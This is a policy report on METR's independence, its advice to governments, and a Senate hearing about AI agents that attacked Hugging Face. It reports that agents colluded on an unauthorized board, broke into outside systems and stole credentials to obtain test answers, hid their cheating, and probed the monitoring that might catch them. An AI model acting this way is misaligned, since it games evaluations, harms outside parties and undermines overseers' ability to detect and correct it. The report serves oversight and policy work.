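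The difference matters because a doubling plausibly due in part to automation would cross the policy's threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the assessment but described it as her colleagues' work, took the stronger view that Anthropic had now crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

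Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He wanted Congress to see the full version and backed another writer's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help anyone trying to do the same. But that reason will also apply to most evidence about automated research, so assessments of this risk may always be the hardest to publish.

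Cotra had described the wider problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), where she speaks only for herself. She worried that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it. Accountants can audit a company's books because there are settled rules for keeping them, but AI companies do not make standardized claims about the risk of losing control, and there is no agreed method for measuring it. Even good results on tests of a model's behavior may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. She argued that the field will struggle to develop standards if outsiders reach their verdicts by expert judgment on secret evidence. Embedded evaluators can make those judgments better informed, but other researchers still need to see the evidence to dispute those judgments.

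### How independent METR is

If readers have to take some of METR's conclusions on trust, its independence from the companies matters a great deal. In September, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies. Critics also pointed to ties between people at METR and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on AI risk.

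Some of the ties are personal. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, whose ideas METR credited in its original proposal for safety policies. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Axios that he joined after the investigation ended. That timing would mean the investigator was not examining a spouse's organization, but the concern remains for future investigations of OpenAI. Another person had recently left Anthropic for METR. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move in either direction between the industry and auditing.

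AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well placed to evaluate its models. A strict ban on former employees and their relatives would indeed exclude many people who know where to look for problems. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports on companies. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it does not remove the conflict.

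METR has a stronger claim to independence in its funding. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding program at TED), The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Less than a year earlier, it had estimated that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work. With that much money from other donors, METR can displease an AI company without putting its budget at risk.

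METR accepts a great deal of free use of AI companies' models, for its own research and engineering as well as for testing. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR could now pay for more of its model use, but donations cannot buy access to an unreleased model or a desk in the company's offices. An evaluator that expects to need that access again has a reason to soften its criticism.

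METR's published work gives some evidence that it has not been. METR told readers that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, and that the company's public wording was less informative than its private figures. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and explained how they differed. The second version reflected changes METR expected Anthropic to make. But this evidence all comes from engagements that Anthropic agreed to, and it can't show what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that threatened a major release.

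Companies can also refuse outside testing. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British AI safety institute, the same month it promised to admit embedded evaluators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety nonprofit SaferAI, told Axios that the companies' new transparency measures were good but depended only on their goodwill, which he did not think was enough. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Because the developer hires the auditor, the law will also need a way to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one.

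## Advice and testimony to governments

Between June 2023 and March 2025, METR sent comments on AI policy to five federal bodies. The comments are METR's rather than Painter's own, although he was its policy director by the time of the last one.

### Comments to five agencies

In June 2023, METR contributed to an AI accountability inquiry by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy. A year later, it commented on a draft guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, on the risks of generative AI. In September 2024, METR asked the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST, to expand its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models with more advice on bringing out a model's full abilities in tests and on making safeguards robust.

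In October 2024, METR wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, about its proposal to make companies report on their largest AI models and computing clusters. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supported the proposal because it would let the government see what the biggest developers were doing. It mainly asked that companies report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The executive order behind the rule had named all four, but BIS had left them out of the proposed text.

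METR also suggested changing a word where BIS asked what companies had done to improve "performance" on these tests. On a test of help with biological weapons, a higher score means a more dangerous model, so METR proposed "safety" instead. It also asked BIS to encrypt its email and strictly limit access, since the reports would be sensitive.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. That March, METR raised reporting again with the White House science office, which was preparing AI Action Plan. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) recommended four priorities:

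- Work with leading developers to improve their security and internal controls.
- Have NIST lead the writing of narrow standards for how and when developers measure dangerous capabilities.
- Prepare rules on reporting, outside oversight and security for the largest or most capable systems.
- Measure how far AI has automated research at the leading developers and in other critical industries.

METR was cautious about compulsory rules. It asked the government to prepare and consider them "as future circumstances may warrant," so that agencies would already know how to review a developer's plans in an emergency. It thought existing agencies could do this without a new regulatory framework. It was firmer about standards, arguing that developers could not ensure on their own that everyone followed them. It quoted Google DeepMind's warning that its safeguards would protect society only if other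 companies provided similar protection. Anthropic made much the same argument a year later when it gave up some of its promises.

METR suggested tracking automated research by having developers report figures such as how much of their research budget they spent on computing and on labor. Twenty months later, METR still needed Anthropic's consent to get and publish such evidence.

In June 2025, METR published its views on what companies should disclose about the risks from their most capable models. A year later, the Hugging Face incident gave Congress a concrete reason to consider the question.

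### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Painter testified on September 30, 2026, before a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The full committee's official page for the hearing, *Rogue AI* (2026), lists Painter first among the witnesses. Hawley had already opened his own investigation of OpenAI and, according to IAPP, had sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the attack. He also invited Altman to testify, but Altman declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

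According to figures Painter gave, reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents to test their cybersecurity skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, which OpenAI had not authorized, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 eventually took part in compromising Hugging Face.

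The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and OpenAI later said the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI didn't discover that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behavior, and by then Hugging Face had called the FBI.

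Painter told the senators that the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating. He described the attack as "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal that the agents had pursued." Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated, explained in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that even after the agents had the answers, they kept working together to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them. She compared them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage.

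This fits METR's finding in May that agents were cheating to finish tasks rather than seeking power. But it also shows that ordinary cheating can grow into an attack on another company when hundreds of agents cooperate, so the distinction between cheating and seeking power is less reassuring than it was.

### Six days at OpenAI

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role, METR proposed a standard way to investigate such cases. It wanted companies to track incidents in which agents defy their developers or users, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them closely.

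Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause. If a particular round of training had rewarded the behavior, for example, a fix that only blocked this one route would leave the motive in place.

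METR thought investigators would need a lot of access. They would have to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behavior changed. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones to get basic facts out sooner.

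METR got a narrower investigation at OpenAI, limited to six days. Cotra, Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had the messages and files, as well as 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw chains of thought.

One of the AI agents the researchers relied on for the analysis had taken part in the hack. Cotra told Axios that they did not believe it had deceived them, but they had no way to confirm this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation." Hugging Face and OpenAI also examined the attack themselves, so the basic account doesn't rest on this analysis alone. Findings about what the agents were thinking are harder to check.

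The researchers focused on July 7 to 13, although OpenAI had seen agents take unexpected actions and leave their test environments as early as May. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, the investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's response. So the investigation could not establish how often this had happened before or whether OpenAI should have stopped it.

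Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, complained about these limits at the hearing. He compared METR's position to being invited to Jurassic Park to look into one worker's death and barred from asking about the other dinosaur escapes (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Two other critics, Arnold and Llerena, wrote in Common Dreams that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and has subpoena power. The new body could compel documents and testimony, and bring in outside experts such as METR.

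That would fix a problem METR cannot fix with more care or funding. METR can turn down an assessment if the terms are too narrow, but then the public might learn nothing.

### Painter's case for disclosure

In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter covered the Hugging Face incident, industry-wide patterns in the risks from AI agents, and ways to anticipate future incidents. He opened by saying that as interest in AI and concern about it grew, policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems."

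By then, similar behavior was well documented across companies. METR's Frontier Risk Report had described 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and other developers had disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. OpenAI's case stood out for its scale and for the number of agents working together.

Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Painter's answer was more public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of the incidents they cause. Test results can warn people about what is coming, while incident reports show what agents do outside tests. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public, so lawmakers don't know how common they are.

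Disclosure is limited because a company can only report what it has noticed. OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its own agents had attacked another company, so a strict reporting deadline would not have helped during that time.

### Liability and required inspection

"If you break it, you pay for it," Hawley said at the hearing. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), his planned bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit a crime.

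Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing law could already cover some cases, through state negligence and product-liability claims and the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Part of that view will be tested in a lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed against OpenAI the day before the hearing. The nonprofit accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-access law and wants a court order barring the company's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

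Ohm said criminal law is a poor fit because hacking statutes often require proof of intent and their drafters had human criminals in mind. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay for the harm even if it had been careful.

Under Hawley's bill, a victim would have to prove recklessness by showing what a company knew about its agents and ignored, and most of that evidence is inside the company. Ohm's strict liability proposal would avoid this problem, but as described it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which breached a software platform and injured nobody. Under either approach, the victim would first have to find out whose agents did the damage. Painter's proposal would help Hawley's bill work better, because incident reports could show both who was responsible and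 what the company had known.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, recommended requiring embedded evaluations while companies develop models and use them internally. This comes closest to filling the gap in disclosure, since evaluators inside a company might notice what its staff had missed. He also wanted developers to preserve the readable chain of thought that investigators had relied on at OpenAI. When a senator asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people could not clearly interpret, he replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and Hobbhahn knew of no reliable way to monitor that.

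Kokotajlo also wanted more transparency but did not think it was enough. He estimated a 50% chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and proposed cutting the share of computing power they use for AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10%. Of the proposals at the hearing, this one would most directly slow development.

### The China objection

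Several senators worried that safeguards would let China take the lead. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" if China did not adopt similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no halt, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, having severely restricted the internet and social media, would suddenly let rogue agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy and society.

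Gallego's reply only partly answers Peters. Beijing does have its own reasons to want agents under control, as Gallego said, but China could police agents strictly at home and still train more capable models as fast as it can. Peters's objection applies much more to Kokotajlo's proposal than to Painter's, because reporting an incident takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment but doesn't require a company to stop training anything. A very detailed report might teach competitors something useful, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. A reporting law could address this by having companies send sensitive details to the government and only a summary to the public.

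### Reporting and assessment rules now

The day before the hearing, AI executives meeting Trump at the White House signed a document calling for "layers of controls and audits" at their companies. Trump called it "morally binding." Kim said at the hearing that there was growing understanding that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how the White House responded in October after Anthropic reported that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official,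 in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the government. NIST and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

Federal law does not yet require frontier developers to submit to independent assessment. Lawmakers have proposed several ways to change that or to tighten control of agents:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
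| FRONTIER Act | Require independent audits, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Have the Department of Energy run a program to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control |
| Warner's bill | Have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI agents |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | Have NIST write standards to help companies identify the agents on their networks and who is behind them |
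| AI Kill Switch Act | Let federal authorities halt AI models |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to what METR has asked for. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader AI bill, the Great American AI Act. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes the House proposal, under which the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. This could make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one. CFO Dive reports that the act would also create an undersecretary of commerce for AI security. The bills on agents are narrower. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Gottheimer and Lawler's standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

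California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also explain how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any.
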